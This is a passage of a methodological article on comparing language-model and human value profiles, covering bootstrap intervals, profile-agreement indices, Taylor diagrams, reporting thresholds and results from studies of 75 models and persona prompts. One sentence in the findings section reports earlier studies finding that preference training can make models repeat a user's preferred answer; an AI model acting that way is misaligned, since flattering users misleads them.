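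Researchers can estimate the uncertainty of a result with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many artificial samples. For each sample, they draw the original number of people at random with replacement, keeping each person's scores together to preserve the relations between values. They draw prompt wordings in the same way, along with runs within each wording, and then recalculate both measures. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. Resampling only the runs would make the interval too narrow for a claim about how a model responds to prompts in general. For RMSE, the interval also tends to be too high, because each artificial sample adds sampling error to data that already contain it.

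Known error variances allow a correction. For RMSE, one subtracts the average squared standard error of the model and human scores from the squared RMSE. An RMSE of 0.50, with standard errors of 0.30 and 0.05, becomes

$$\sqrt{0.50^2-0.30^2-0.05^2}=0.40$$

When the true difference is small, the number under the square root can be negative, which means the data cannot distinguish the profiles from identical ones. Researchers should report this result rather than just replace it with zero.

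For correlations, the correction divides the observed value by $\sqrt{R_mR_h}$. In the table, dividing the observed correlation of 0.47 by 0.52 recovers the true 0.9. When reliability is low, the correction is sensitive to errors in the reliability estimates. The product of the two reliabilities here is 0.27, and an estimate of 0.20 would have produced an impossible correlation of 1.05. The uncorrected value should always be reported with the corrected one.

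Both corrections assume independent errors. A strongly worded item can lower the ratings of both people and models, as the agency items probably did in Lau and colleagues' questionnaire. Such a shared error makes the profiles look more similar, and adding runs or respondents will not remove it.

### How little ten axes can establish

More runs make each score more precise but do not add axes. The usual test of a Pearson correlation calculates

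$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{k-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with a threshold that depends on the number of axes, $k$. The table gives the smallest correlation that passes the two-sided test at the 5% level, and the approximate 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.9.

| Number of axes | Example | Smallest significant correlation | Interval around 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Moral foundations | 0.88 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
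| 6 | Themes of an ideal AI | 0.81 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 10 | Schwartz's basic values | 0.63 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 19 | Schwartz's narrower values | 0.46 | 0.75 to 0.96 |

With five axes, a correlation of 0.9 is compatible with almost anything from no agreement to near-perfect agreement. Spearman correlation is even less informative, because five values can be ranked in only 120 ways and only a complete match or a complete reversal is statistically significant in the exact test. Even with ten axes, two models with correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 are very hard to tell apart by those correlations.

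Even these thresholds are too low, because the test treats the axes as independent draws from a larger population. Schwartz's ten values are a fixed set arranged in a circle, in which neighbours such as conformity and tradition tend to go together and opposites such as power and universalism tend to conflict. If the ten values carried only as much information as four independent ones, the threshold would rise from 0.63 to 0.95. Carlier and colleagues also note that psychological ratings probably violate the independence assumption, and that it is unclear whether measures based on only six emotions are less reliable than those based on more.

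The Norwegian moral foundations data from the section on distances show how misleading the usual test can be. Suppose a model gives care and fairness the same score, and gives loyalty, authority and sanctity a single lower score. Its correlation with the Norwegian averages is 0.97 (calculated from the published means), and the test gives a probability of about 0.006 of a result this extreme by chance. But care and fairness tend to rise and fall together, as do the other three foundations. If a model's scores varied only between these two groups, and either group was equally likely to score higher, the model would match the human order by chance half the time.

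The test also uses the wrong baseline, a correlation of zero. Most human profiles already correlate well above zero with one another because of the shared pattern, so a significant result may show only that the model isn't wholly unlike people. Correlations between real profiles with no particular connection, such as those of randomly paired respondents or different countries, make a better baseline because they reflect both the shared pattern and the relations between axes.

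### Matched and mismatched profiles

Robert McCrae used this kind of baseline to compare agreement measures. His *A note on some measures of profile agreement* (2008) tested four indices on the NEO Personality Inventory-3, a questionnaire that scores five broad personality factors and 30 narrower facets. The test paired people's self-ratings with ratings by observers who knew the person they rated. In matched pairs both ratings described the same person, while in mismatched pairs the observer had rated someone else. A good index should give matched pairs higher scores than mismatched pairs.

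This test has an independent record of which profiles belong together, which Carlier and colleagues' clustering lacked. McCrae compared the Pearson correlation, Cattell's $r_p$ (a distance converted to a correlation-like scale), his own coefficient $r_{pa}$, and the double-entry intraclass correlation. The last enters each pair of scores twice, once in each order, before correlating them, so differences in elevation and scatter lower the result.

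For profiles of the five factors, McCrae's coefficient and the double-entry correlation performed about equally well, and both separated matched from mismatched pairs better than Cattell's index. For facet profiles, the double-entry correlation was the best of the four indices. The fourth, the Pearson correlation, did better than McCrae had expected. These results come from personality ratings, so they don't show which index is best for value profiles.

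Before testing any model, researchers could use national samples to check how well each index distinguishes one country from another. They would randomly split each country's respondents into two halves and calculate a mean profile for each half. Two halves from the same country form a matched pair, and two halves from different countries form a mismatched pair. With 20 countries, comparing every first half with every second half gives 20 matched and 380 mismatched pairs. A simple score for an index is the share of comparisons in which a matched pair agrees better than a mismatched one, where 50% is chance. Choosing the index on human data alone also prevents researchers from picking whichever one makes a model look good.

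A language model can then replace one of the halves. It answers the questionnaire as a typical resident of each country, and the test shows whether its profile for a country fits that country's people better than it fits others. Suppose the invented model from the example above, when asked to answer as someone from country X, moves towards that country by half of the country's departure from the international average. Its raw correlation is then 0.97 with country X and 0.90 with country Y. Both are high, and only the difference between them shows that the model has picked up anything about country X. After axis centring, the correlations are 0.44 with country X and −0.44 with country Y.

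This design also eases the problem of having few axes, because the evidence accumulates over countries. Since each country appears in many of the 380 mismatched pairs, the pairs are not independent. To test for chance, researchers can shuffle the country labels of the model profiles many times and count how often the shuffled labels match as well as the real ones. Similar countries make the task harder. A model's profile for Norway that fits Sweden slightly better than Norway is a much smaller failure than one that fits Nigeria better, so the results should show which countries the model confuses.

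A model with no assigned persona has no country to match. Researchers can instead use an index to check whether separate sets of runs from that model agree more with each other than with runs from other models. If they don't, the model has no stable profile that distinguishes it from the others.

An index can also do well in this test without measuring people's priorities. If the people of one country use the upper end of every rating scale, an index that responds to elevation will easily distinguish them on that basis alone. Repeating the test after centring each profile shows how much of the index's success depended on elevation.

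## Combining direction and magnitude without losing either

The choice between cosine similarity, correlation and RMSE depends on what the model's profile is for, as does whether a difference in elevation should count against the model. Several indices combine direction and magnitude into one number, but each fixes in advance how much agreement in one can make up for disagreement in the other.

### Which differences change a decision

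Suppose a decision rule scores each option on two values, multiplies each score by that value's weight, and picks the option with the highest total. Option A scores (1, 0) and option B scores (0, 2). With weights of 3 and 1, A gets 3 and B gets 2, so the rule picks A. Multiplying both weights by ten gives totals of 30 and 20, so the rule still picks A. Adding 2 to both original weights makes them 5 and 3. A then gets 5 and B gets 6, so the rule picks B.

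Adding a constant to every weight changes each option's total by that constant times the sum of the option's scores. B's scores add up to 2 and A's only to 1, so B gains more. If every option's scores had the same sum, as when each option divides the same budget differently, every total would change by the same amount.

RMSE is misleading for both changes in this example. It is 20.1 between the weights (3, 1) and (30, 10), although they always lead to the same choice, and only 2.0 between (3, 1) and (5, 3). The cosine is 1 for the first pair and 0.976 for the second. Cosine similarity therefore suits this kind of decision, provided that a weight of zero means the value has no influence.

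Two profiles with a cosine slightly below 1 can still imply very different trade-offs. Lau and colleagues collected human and model ratings of an ideal AI, and the raw cosine between the average ratings was 0.989. If the ratings served as weights, a one-unit gain in agency would offset a loss of 0.51 units in ethics under the human ratings (3.55/6.93), but only 0.18 units under the models' ratings (1.79/9.81).

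The overall size of the weights matters when a value is weighed against something outside the profile. If the value has a weight of 3, an action that scores 1 on it is worth 3, so a rule that subtracts a penalty of 4 rejects the action. Doubling the weight makes the same action worthwhile. Size also matters when choices are partly random. In the logistic model that economists often use, an option that leads by 1 point is chosen 73% of the time, and doubling all the weights raises this to 88%. And if a model stands in for survey respondents, its scores themselves have to be right.

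| Use of the profile | What has to match | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by weighted sum | Ratios between weights | Cosine from a meaningful zero |
| Choosing by weighted sum when all options have the same total score | Relative gaps between weights | Pearson correlation |
| Ranking values | Order | Spearman correlation |
| Weighing values against an outside cost | Size of the weights | Signed errors and RMSE |
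| Predicting questionnaire answers | The scores | Signed errors and RMSE |

Carlier and colleagues also advise researchers to start from the question they want to answer. They point out that a distance of zero means two profiles are identical, while a correlation of zero means they are no more alike than chance would make them. Any index that combines distance and correlation has to convert one to the other's scale.

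### Concordance and double-entry correlation

Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, published in 1989, lowers the Pearson correlation when two profiles differ in elevation or scatter. With $E$ for elevation, $S$ for scatter and $r$ for the Pearson correlation, it is

$$\text{CCC}=\frac{2rS_hS_m}{S_h^2+S_m^2+(E_m-E_h)^2}=1-\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{S_h^2+S_m^2+(E_m-E_h)^2}$$

The denominator is what the squared RMSE would be if the profiles kept their elevations and scatters but had zero correlation. For the six ratings of an ideal AI, the denominator is 12.37 and the actual squared RMSE is 5.03, so the coefficient is 0.59. These figures, like the others for this example, were calculated from the published averages.

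The double-entry intraclass correlation counts each pair of scores in both orders, so six themes give 12 pairs, with the same 12 scores on each side. Its formula is

$$\text{ICC}_{DE}=\frac{2rS_hS_m-\tfrac12(E_m-E_h)^2}{S_h^2+S_m^2+\tfrac12(E_m-E_h)^2}=1-\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{S_h^2+S_m^2+\tfrac12(E_m-E_h)^2}$$

Here the denominator is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the 12. It is 11.08 in the example, which gives a coefficient of 0.55.

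When two profiles have the same elevation, both formulas reduce to Zegers and ten Berge's coefficient of additivity, which is 0.75 for the example after profile centring. As the difference in elevation between profiles with the same shape grows, Lin's coefficient falls towards 0 and the double-entry correlation towards −1. A double-entry correlation of −0.5 could therefore reflect conflicting priorities, or it could come from a model with exactly the human shape and a scatter of 0.7 that rates every value 2.4 points higher. Carlier and colleagues found the double-entry correlation as inconsistent as the Pearson correlation. Both grouped with cosine similarity in the three studies of couples but not in the two cross-cultural ones.

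Both coefficients have an advantage over RMSE, which can favour a flat profile over one with the right order. A flat profile never scores above 0 on either coefficient. When elevations are equal and the correlation is positive, both coefficients are highest when the model's scatter equals the human scatter.

This advantage disappears when elevations differ. Suppose the models kept their average elevation of 8.08 and their correlation of 0.976 with the human profile, but had exactly the human scatter instead of 2.13 times as much. RMSE would fall from 2.24 to 1.63. Yet Lin's coefficient would also fall, from 0.59 to 0.56, and the double-entry correlation from 0.55 to 0.45, so both would present the improvement as a loss. The error shrinks, but the denominator shrinks faster. For a given positive correlation, Lin's coefficient peaks at

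$$S_m=\sqrt{S_h^2+(E_m-E_h)^2}$$

or 1.57 times the human scatter in this case. Centring both profiles first removes the problem. The coefficient then rises from 0.75 to 0.98 when the scatter is corrected, and the difference in elevation can be reported separately.

*Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) reports Lin's coefficient alongside a rank correlation and RMSE. People and three models from 2024 and 2025 rated speakers on traits such as competence and likeability, using a seven-point scale. The speakers gave either exact or approximate numbers, such as "$500" or "about $500" for a bicycle. These ratings are judgements of other people, not value profiles, but here too a model can match the human pattern and get its strength wrong.

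Given the same instructions as people, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Spearman correlation (0.91), which measures how well a model matches the order of the human means, but last on concordance (0.62) and RMSE (1.26). GPT-4o-mini had a lower Spearman correlation (0.86) but a higher concordance (0.70) and a smaller RMSE (0.81).

Mühlenbernd also measures strength separately with an effect size ratio, the model's difference between two conditions divided by the human difference. When Claude Sonnet 4 received an example of reasoning about what else the speaker could have said, its scores moved closer to the human scores on the general indices, with concordance rising from 0.73 to 0.75 and RMSE falling from 0.77 to 0.72. But the model reproduced the main differences between exact and approximate speakers less accurately, as the ratio's average distance from 1 increased from 0.85 to 1.24.

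Concordance can also be low when the errors are small. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* (2026) had three AI agents rate Chinese occupations on personality traits and vocational interests. Intraclass correlations between the agents were 0.52 for conscientiousness and 0.37 for neuroticism, yet the average deviations for the personality traits were among the smallest in the study, with conscientiousness at 0.11 points on a five-point scale. Intraclass correlations compare disagreement with the spread of the scores, so even small disagreements lower the correlation substantially when the scores hardly vary.

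The ideal-AI ratings have the same problem when agency is left out. Centred RMSE falls from 1.56 to 0.46, but centred concordance also falls, from 0.75 to 0.04, because the human averages for the other five themes are close together. The low coefficient correctly indicates that the models don't reproduce the human pattern among these themes, but only the scatter or the scores can show that the pattern is faint.

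### Cattell's and McCrae's coefficients

Cattell's $r_p$ starts with a distance and rescales it to look like a correlation:

$$r_p=\frac{2K-D^2}{2K+D^2}$$

$D^2$ is the sum of the squared differences across the axes, with each difference first divided by the human standard deviation on that axis. $K$ is the median of a chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared random numbers. Budescu sets the degrees of freedom to one less than the number of axes, so $K$ is 4.35 for six axes. This choice puts $r_p$ near 0 for two people paired at random if the axes are uncorrelated and normally distributed.

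For the six themes, $D^2$ is 4.95 and $r_p$ is 0.28. A flat profile at the human elevation would have an $r_p$ of 0.73. Although $r_p$ resembles a correlation, it can be high for a profile with no priorities if the values are close to the human ones. Consistent with this, Carlier and colleagues found that it behaved like the distance measures.

McCrae's coefficient gives extra credit for agreement on unusual scores, because two ratings that both describe someone as exceptionally anxious are better evidence of agreement than two that describe the person as average. If $M_i$ is the mean of the two standardised scores on an axis and $d_i$ is their difference, then

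$$I_{pa}=\frac{k+2\sum M_i^2-\sum d_i^2}{\sqrt{10k}},\qquad r_{pa}=\frac{I_{pa}}{\sqrt{k-2+I_{pa}^2}}$$

This works poorly when the reference is a sample mean. Standardising subtracts the mean on each axis, so the human profile becomes a row of zeros, with no unusual values for a model to match. Even a model identical to the human average would then score only 0.36 with six axes. The models' average profile scores 0.22, which looks very low unless the reader knows about this limit.

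The double-entry correlation has the same difficulty. The documentation of *iccde*, an R package that calculates it, recommends standardising questionnaire scores first. That makes sense when two observers describe one person, as in *A note on some measures of profile agreement*. But if a researcher standardises the ideal-AI ratings with the mean and standard deviation of the same people who supply the reference profile, the coefficient falls from 0.55 to −0.40, and no model could score above 0. Standardising with outside norms avoids this, for instance by standardising both a model's profile and a Norwegian profile on an international sample before comparing them.

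### Multiplying correlation by closeness

Lau and colleagues use a different combination for language models. Their profile-fidelity score multiplies the Pearson correlation by a "distance similarity", which falls from 1 towards 0 as centred RMSE grows:

$$\text{fidelity}=r\times\frac{1}{1+\text{centred RMSE}}$$

For the average profiles, the combined score is 0.976 × 0.390, or 0.38. The score multiplies the components so that a model has to do adequately on both. A model loses points if it has the right order but exaggerates the gaps, or if it has gaps of the right size in the wrong order. Centring the profiles first limits the comparison to relative priorities, so the difference in elevation has no effect on the score.

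The fidelity score depends on the unit of measurement. If people and models had given the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, centred RMSE would be 15.6 instead of 1.56, and the score would fall from 0.38 to 0.06 even though the agreement was the same. This happens because the 1 in the denominator stands for one scale point, which is a tenth of the original scale but a hundredth of the larger one.

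Dividing centred RMSE by the human scatter before adding 1 solves this problem. The score is then 0.45 on either scale. Another solution is to divide a distance by the largest distance the scale allows. One of Budescu's indices uses the largest possible distance from a reference profile, on the grounds that a standard based on many people has a special status in the comparison. On this index, the models' average ratings are 32% of the way from the human profile to the most distant possible profile. Unlike the fidelity score, Budescu's index includes the difference in elevation.

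Multiplication also lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on the other. A correlation of 0.5 and a distance similarity of 0.8 give a product of 0.40, as do a correlation of 0.98 and a distance similarity of about 0.41. The first model's pattern only weakly resembles the human one, while the second model's pattern is nearly the same as the human one but has the wrong magnitude.

These two models could not both occur with Lau and colleagues' human profile, because the correlation limits how small the error can be. With a correlation of 0.5 and a human scatter of 1.33, distance similarity can be at most 0.47. But the problem also arises within this limit. A model that gives agency 0 and every other theme 10, as four of the 75 did, has a correlation of 0.98 and a fidelity score of 0.29. A model with a correlation of only 0.6 gets the same score if its scatter is 0.80 and its gaps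 are small enough.

For a given positive correlation, the fidelity score is highest when centred RMSE is lowest, so, like RMSE, it favours gaps smaller than the human ones. When the correlation is negative, a larger error raises the score. A model with a correlation of −0.5 scores −0.20 if its centred RMSE is 1.5, but −0.13 if its error is twice as large. This didn't affect the ranking of the 75 models, since none had a negative average correlation, but it could affect rankings based on a human profile that is harder to match than one with a single very low score.

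Lau and colleagues publish the correlation and the distance similarity beside the fidelity score, so readers can see why a model lost points. They also call the score a descriptive index that no one has yet validated against models' behaviour. Publishing the components removes most of the risk of misreading an individual score, but how models rank still depends on the unit and on the score's implicit trade-off between direction and magnitude.

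### Plots that keep the components apart

Lau and colleagues also plot each model as a point, with correlation on the horizontal axis and distance similarity on the vertical axis, so the best models are at the upper right. The quarter of models with the lowest fidelity scores still had an average correlation of 0.93, but their average distance similarity was only 0.31, compared with 0.51 for the top quarter. These models are low on the plot but not far to the left, so their problem is the size of the gaps.

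Height on this plot doesn't show whether the gaps are too large or too small. At a correlation of 0.976 and a human scatter of 1.33, a model has a centred RMSE of 1.0 whether its scatter is 1.7 times the human scatter or a quarter of it, so the two cases would appear at the same point. Lau and colleagues therefore use triangles to mark the models with an unusually large gap between agency and the other themes.

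A diagram from climate science shows the scatter directly. Taylor (2001), in *Summarizing multiple aspects of model performance in a single diagram*, introduced it to compare climate models with observations. It works because the identity for centred RMSE has the same form as the law of cosines for a triangle:

$$(\text{centred RMSE})^2=S_h^2+S_m^2-2S_hS_m r$$

Two sides of the triangle are the human and model scatters, the cosine of the angle between them is the correlation, and the third side is the centred RMSE. Dividing all three sides by the human scatter puts the human profile at the point (1, 0). A model's distance from the origin is then the ratio of its scatter to the human scatter, the cosine of its angle from the horizontal axis is the correlation, and its distance from the human point is the centred RMSE in units of human scatter.

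| Profile | Correlation | Angle | Scatter ratio | Coordinates | Distance from human point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 75 models | 0.976 | 12° | 2.13 | (2.08, 0.46) | 1.18 |
| Agency 0, all other themes 10 | 0.983 | 11° | 2.81 | (2.76, 0.51) | 1.83 |
| Average of 75 models, agency left out | 0.04 | 88° | 1.45 | (0.05, 1.45) | 1.73 |
| Flat | undefined | none | 0 | (0, 0) | 1.00 |

The models' average profile lies in almost the same direction as the human profile but more than twice as far out. The origin, where all flat profiles lie, is closer to the human point than the models' average is. Without the agency theme, the models' point moves almost to the vertical axis, which marks a correlation of zero. Models with negative correlations lie to the left of that axis. The distance in the third row uses the human scatter over the remaining five themes, which is only 0.27 points, so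 it can't be compared in scale points with the distances in the other rows.

Taylor uses 28 climate models of the yearly cycle of rainfall over India to show what the diagram adds. Three models had similarly high correlations with the observations, but one had far too little seasonal variation and another far too much. A fourth had about the right amount of variation, but its monsoon came too early. These faults are hard to see in 28 overlapping rainfall curves, but they put the models in clearly different parts of the diagram.

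The diagram leaves out elevation because it uses centred profiles. Taylor suggests attaching a line to each model's point, at a right angle to the line between that point and the reference. Its length is the difference between the means. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance from the reference to the end of this line is the full RMSE. In the example, the centred RMSE is 1.56 and the difference between the means is 1.61, so the full RMSE is 2.24. The line also needs a plus or minus sign, because its length doesn't show whether the model's ratings are too high or too low.

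Repeated runs can appear as separate points. Taylor plotted six simulations by one climate model this way. The points lay close together, so he concluded that most of the larger differences between models were probably real. He also compared two sets of rainfall observations. Their correlation was 0.997, but the seasonal variation was substantially smaller in one, so he could not expect a model to match the strength of the pattern exactly. Comparing two human samples could provide the same check for value profiles.

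Climate researchers often weight locations unequally. PCMDI's *Taylor diagram primer* weights each grid cell by its share of the total area. A researcher could similarly give less weight to values that overlap, but the means, scatters, correlation and RMSE must all use the same weights for the three sides to form a triangle.

Taylor argues that no single score is right for every use, because the relative importance of pattern and amplitude depends on the application. In one revised climate model, the correlation for sea-level pressure fell slightly but RMSE improved because the amount of variation was closer to that observed, so whether the revision was an improvement is partly a matter of judgement.

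He nevertheless sets two conditions for a reasonable score. It should rise with the correlation when the scatter stays the same, and it should rise as the scatter approaches the observed scatter when the correlation stays the same. The inverse of RMSE fails the second condition at low correlations. One of the two scores he offers as examples is

$$\frac{4(1+r)}{(q+1/q)^2(1+r_0)}$$

where $q$ is the scatter ratio and $r_0$ is the highest correlation that random variation allows. A ratio of 2 and a ratio of ½ get the same penalty. His other score raises $(1+r)$ and $(1+r_0)$ to the fourth power, which makes a low correlation more costly.

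With $r_0$ set to 1, the models' average ratings get 0.58 on the first score and 0.56 on the second. A model with the same scatter as the human ratings but no correlation with them would get 0.50 and 0.06. The exponent therefore determines whether the models' average profile scores slightly or far above an unrelated one. Two of Taylor's rainfall models swapped ranks when he switched between the two scores.

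### A procedure for reporting agreement

A complete report can give the components in a fixed order, starting with the purpose and the scale. In the example, the purpose might be to test whether language models share people's priorities for AI systems and hold them about as strongly. People and models both rated importance from 0 to 10. The questions were almost the same, but people answered "as an AI user" and models "as an AI model", so some differences may come from the role. The human reference is the mean of ratings from 376 US adults, and Lau and colleagues do not treat it as a standard for people in general.

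Next, the table gives the signed errors in scale points and in human standard deviations, because readers cannot recover them from any summary. The results of leaving out each theme in turn follow.

| Theme | Signed error | In human standard deviations | Correlation without it | Scatter ratio without it | RMSE without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | +2.88 | +1.11 | 0.98 | 2.08 | 2.09 |
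| Social good | +2.49 | +1.09 | 0.97 | 2.14 | 2.19 |
| Performance | +2.51 | +1.00 | 0.98 | 2.11 | 2.19 |
| Adaptive capacity | +1.58 | +0.72 | 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.35 |
| Relational integration | +1.95 | +0.81 | 0.98 | 2.14 | 2.30 |
| Agency | −1.76 | −0.60 | 0.04 | 1.45 | 2.33 |

Agency is the only theme the models underrate. Its error is the smallest of the six when measured in standard deviations, because people disagree about agency more than about any other theme. A theme can therefore have the most influence on how closely the profiles agree in shape without having a large error.

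The next three figures are the difference in elevation, +1.61 points; the scatter ratio, 2.13; and the shape coefficient, a Pearson correlation of 0.98, reported alongside a Spearman correlation of 0.49. *Regional Cultures and the Psychological Geography of Switzerland* similarly calculates separate indices for elevation, scatter and shape when it compares the personality profiles of Swiss residents with the average profile of their canton. But its elevation index is an absolute difference. A signed difference takes no more work to calculate and would also show whether residents score above or below their canton's average.

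RMSE then gives a total error of 2.24 points. Elevation accounts for 51% of the squared RMSE, scatter for 45% and shape for 4%. Research on personality change often reports the total in stages, using three distances from Cronbach and Gleser. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* explains that the first distance uses the raw scores, the second uses scores centred on each profile's mean, and the third uses standardised profiles and so reflects only shape. In the example, the squared distances are 30.2, 14.7 and 0.05. The third has a different unit from the other two, so the shares of squared RMSE are easier to compare.

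Each figure also needs a human range and a margin of error. The standard error of the human elevation is at most 0.13 points, whatever the correlations between themes, so the choice of respondents can't explain a difference of 1.61. The models' elevation may still be within the normal range for individuals. If ratings of different themes correlate at 0.5 across people, as assumed in the previous section, the models' average is about 0.85 standard deviations above the human one, and their scatter is about 1.4 times that of a typical person. The usual 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from 0.79 to almost 1, but it treats the six themes as independent draws, so it doesn't reflect the drop to 0.04 when agency is removed.

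Lau and colleagues scored each human respondent against the human mean to give their composite a human range for comparison. The median respondent scored 0.317, and 56 of the 75 models scored higher. They attribute this to the models' regular, prototype-like answers, which resemble an average more than most individuals' answers do, and warn that it shouldn't be taken as a sign that models are more human than people. Separate human ranges for elevation, scatter and correlation would show which of these puts a model close to the average.

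The final step is to compare each figure with its own threshold, set before anyone sees the results. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Question | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the models rate at the human level? | Elevation within 0.5 points | +1.61: no |
| Are their gaps about as large as those between the human averages? | Scatter ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 | 2.13: no |
| Do they reproduce the overall pattern? | Pearson correlation of at least 0.8 | 0.98: yes |
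| Does the pattern hold without any one theme? | At least 0.8 in every case | 0.04 without agency: no |

The limits for the scatter ratio are reciprocals, so gaps a quarter too large count the same as gaps a fifth too small. Mühlenbernd's average distance from 1 does not have this symmetry, because a ratio of 2 is twice as far from 1 as a ratio of ½ is.

Thresholds based on human data are less arbitrary than round numbers. The personality study of Spanish adolescents simulated 50,000 people whose elevation, scatter and shape did not change between two tests, to see how large the three distances could get without real change. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* applied a similar test to college students and counted only results outside the middle 99.9% of its simulated range. On the five broad personality traits, about half of the students had changed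 by the raw and centred distances, but only 35% by the standardised distance. Much of the change was therefore in elevation and scatter. On ten narrower traits, about half had changed by each of the three distances.

Researchers can simulate the same ranges for a language model from the variation between its runs and between human respondents. Each component needs its own range, because noise increases scatter and distance but lowers correlations.

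Carlier and colleagues suggest a simpler check for researchers who have no firm expectations, which is to calculate two very different measures, such as the Spearman correlation and the mean absolute difference, and see whether both support the same conclusion. If only one does, the researchers should make that clear in their conclusion, for example by claiming only similarity in shape.

Separate thresholds do not always produce a ranking. One model may match the human pattern more closely while another more closely matches the sizes of the gaps, and ranking them requires deciding which matters more. To build a leaderboard, evaluators can first exclude models that fail a required threshold, then sort the rest by the measure that fits the leaderboard's purpose, such as error for predicting people's answers or correlation for representing their relative priorities.

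## What studies of language models have found

The 75 models differed greatly in how they rated an ideal AI, which the average ratings don't show. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, came closest to the human profile, while GPT-5 was in the lowest quarter. Almost all the models' ratings correlated highly with people's, so good and poor matches differed mainly in how far the models' ratings were from the human ones. Experiments with personas, moral judgements and social judgements also found that models matched the direction of human responses better than the magnitude, but in some of them the direction was wrong too.

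### An ideal AI, rated by 75 models

To derive the six themes, Lau and colleagues asked 11 language models open-ended questions, in five framings, about what an AI needs to function well, and grouped the answers. People starting from their own answers might have produced different themes. The researchers then had 11 models rank the themes 20 times each, and every model ranked agency last every time.

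For the main comparison, 75 models from ten developers rated 12 items, two for each theme, from 0 to 10. Each model did this ten times, without example answers. The 376 human respondents were US adults aged 19 to 79, recruited through the online panel Prolific. Their two ratings within a theme correlated at 0.77 to 0.85, so the pairs are reasonably consistent. Some theme names fit their items less well. For example, one of the two "social good" items is about clear, relevant and useful outputs, which sounds more like performance.

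Lau and colleagues calculated a fidelity score for every run by multiplying its correlation with the human mean by a measure of closeness, then averaged the ten scores for each model. The table compares the highest and lowest quarters of models by average score. The correlation and centred RMSE in the first row, and everything in the last row, are calculated from the results for individual models.

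| Models | Fidelity | Correlation | Centred RMSE | Gap between agency and the other themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter (19 models) | 0.480 | 0.942 | 1.08 | 5.5 |
| Lowest quarter (18 models) | 0.288 | 0.933 | 2.22 | 8.9 |
| Lowest quarter without Phi4-mini-reasoning | 0.298 | 0.974 | 2.28 | 9.4 |

Phi4-mini-reasoning, with a correlation of only 0.24, lowers the average correlation for the lowest quarter of models. The other 17 models in that quarter correlated more highly with the human ratings than the best models did, so ranking these two groups by correlation would put them in the wrong order for closeness to those ratings.

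The gap between agency and the other themes was wider than the human gap of 3.5 points in 70 of the 75 models, and more than twice as wide in over two thirds of them. Lau and colleagues conclude that the low-scoring models reproduce the human order of themes but exaggerate the differences between them. The exaggeration is clear, but it mostly concerns agency, which also produces nearly all the agreement in shape. For GPT-5, whose ten runs were almost identical, the excess gap accounts for about 93% of the squared centred RMSE (calculated from its published gap). The comparison also overstates the exaggeration somewhat, because averaging across people makes the human mean profile flatter than a typical person's.

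The evidence that models reproduce the human order is weaker. In the ranking task, the models' average order of the themes was ethics, social good, performance, adaptive capacity, relational integration and agency. The 75 models' average ratings gave the same order, although the task was different and most of the models were new. Language models therefore seem to share an order that differs from the human one. The human order is uncertain, except that agency comes last.

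Newer and larger models were not reliably closer to people. Average fidelity was 0.411 for models with names that suggest speed or small size, such as "mini", "Flash" or "Haiku", 0.334 for premium models, and 0.299 for those labelled as reasoning models. Fidelity also varied within families, from 0.484 to 0.116 among Microsoft's Phi models and from 0.575 to 0.293 among OpenAI's GPT models. Kirgis's comparison of moral judgements suggests a similar pattern.

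Lau and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may increase the contrasts between values. Earlier controlled studies found that such training can make models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and it might exaggerate other tendencies too. They present this only as a hypothesis, because comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of any training method.

Two simpler explanations could account for part of the result. Small gaps raise the fidelity score, so Gemma 3 4B ranked tenth even though its correlation of 0.83 was the second lowest. The strongly worded agency items may also contribute. If developers train newer models to reject self-chosen goals, agency ratings will fall and the gap will widen, even if the models' other priorities stay the same.

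Of the 75 models, 56 scored above the median human respondent. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the models' answers being regular and resembling an average. The difference was modest, with the median model at about the 61st percentile of the human scores.

### Personas and real group differences

Researchers often tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Song and colleagues tested whether the resulting changes in its value profile match the differences between real groups. They gave seven open models eight personas in opposed pairs: male and female, aged 20–39 and 80 or over, left-wing and right-wing, and with and without a university education. They measured each persona's shift from the model's ordinary profile and compared the average shift with the corresponding group difference in the European Social Survey, which includes Schwartz's ten values.

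The comparison uses shifts, so a high cosine can't come just from the pattern of values that nearly everyone shares. The table gives the cosine for each persona, using the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and the probabilities that the models assigned to candidate replies to real user queries.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
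| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the 40-item questionnaire, 62 of the 80 shifts (eight personas by ten values) had the same sign as the human difference, compared with about 40 expected by chance. The 21-item version had 55 matching signs and a lower mean cosine, 0.47. These results are for the average of seven models, which often disagreed. On the 40-item version, at least six of the seven moved in the same direction in only 29 of the 80 cases.

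The shifts were also much too large. Song and colleagues measured their size as

$$M=\frac{\text{mean of }|\Delta|}{\sigma_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift in one value and $\sigma_{\text{baseline}}$ is the scatter of the ordinary profile, without a persona, across the ten values. For people, the baseline is the profile from which the group differences are measured. The result was 0.67 for the 40-item questionnaire and 0.20 for people, so the models' shifts were about 3.3 times as large relative to the differences between values. The measure is not Cohen's $d$, a common effect size that divides by how much individuals differ from one another. An $M$ of 0.20 therefore does not say how much two groups of people overlap.

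Without this normalisation, the average shift was 0.46 points for the models and 0.11 for people, a ratio of about 4.2 (calculated from the published averages). The normalised ratio is smaller because the models' ordinary profiles have more scatter than the human one. If a model exaggerates the differences between values even without a persona, dividing by its scatter hides some of the exaggeration in its shifts.

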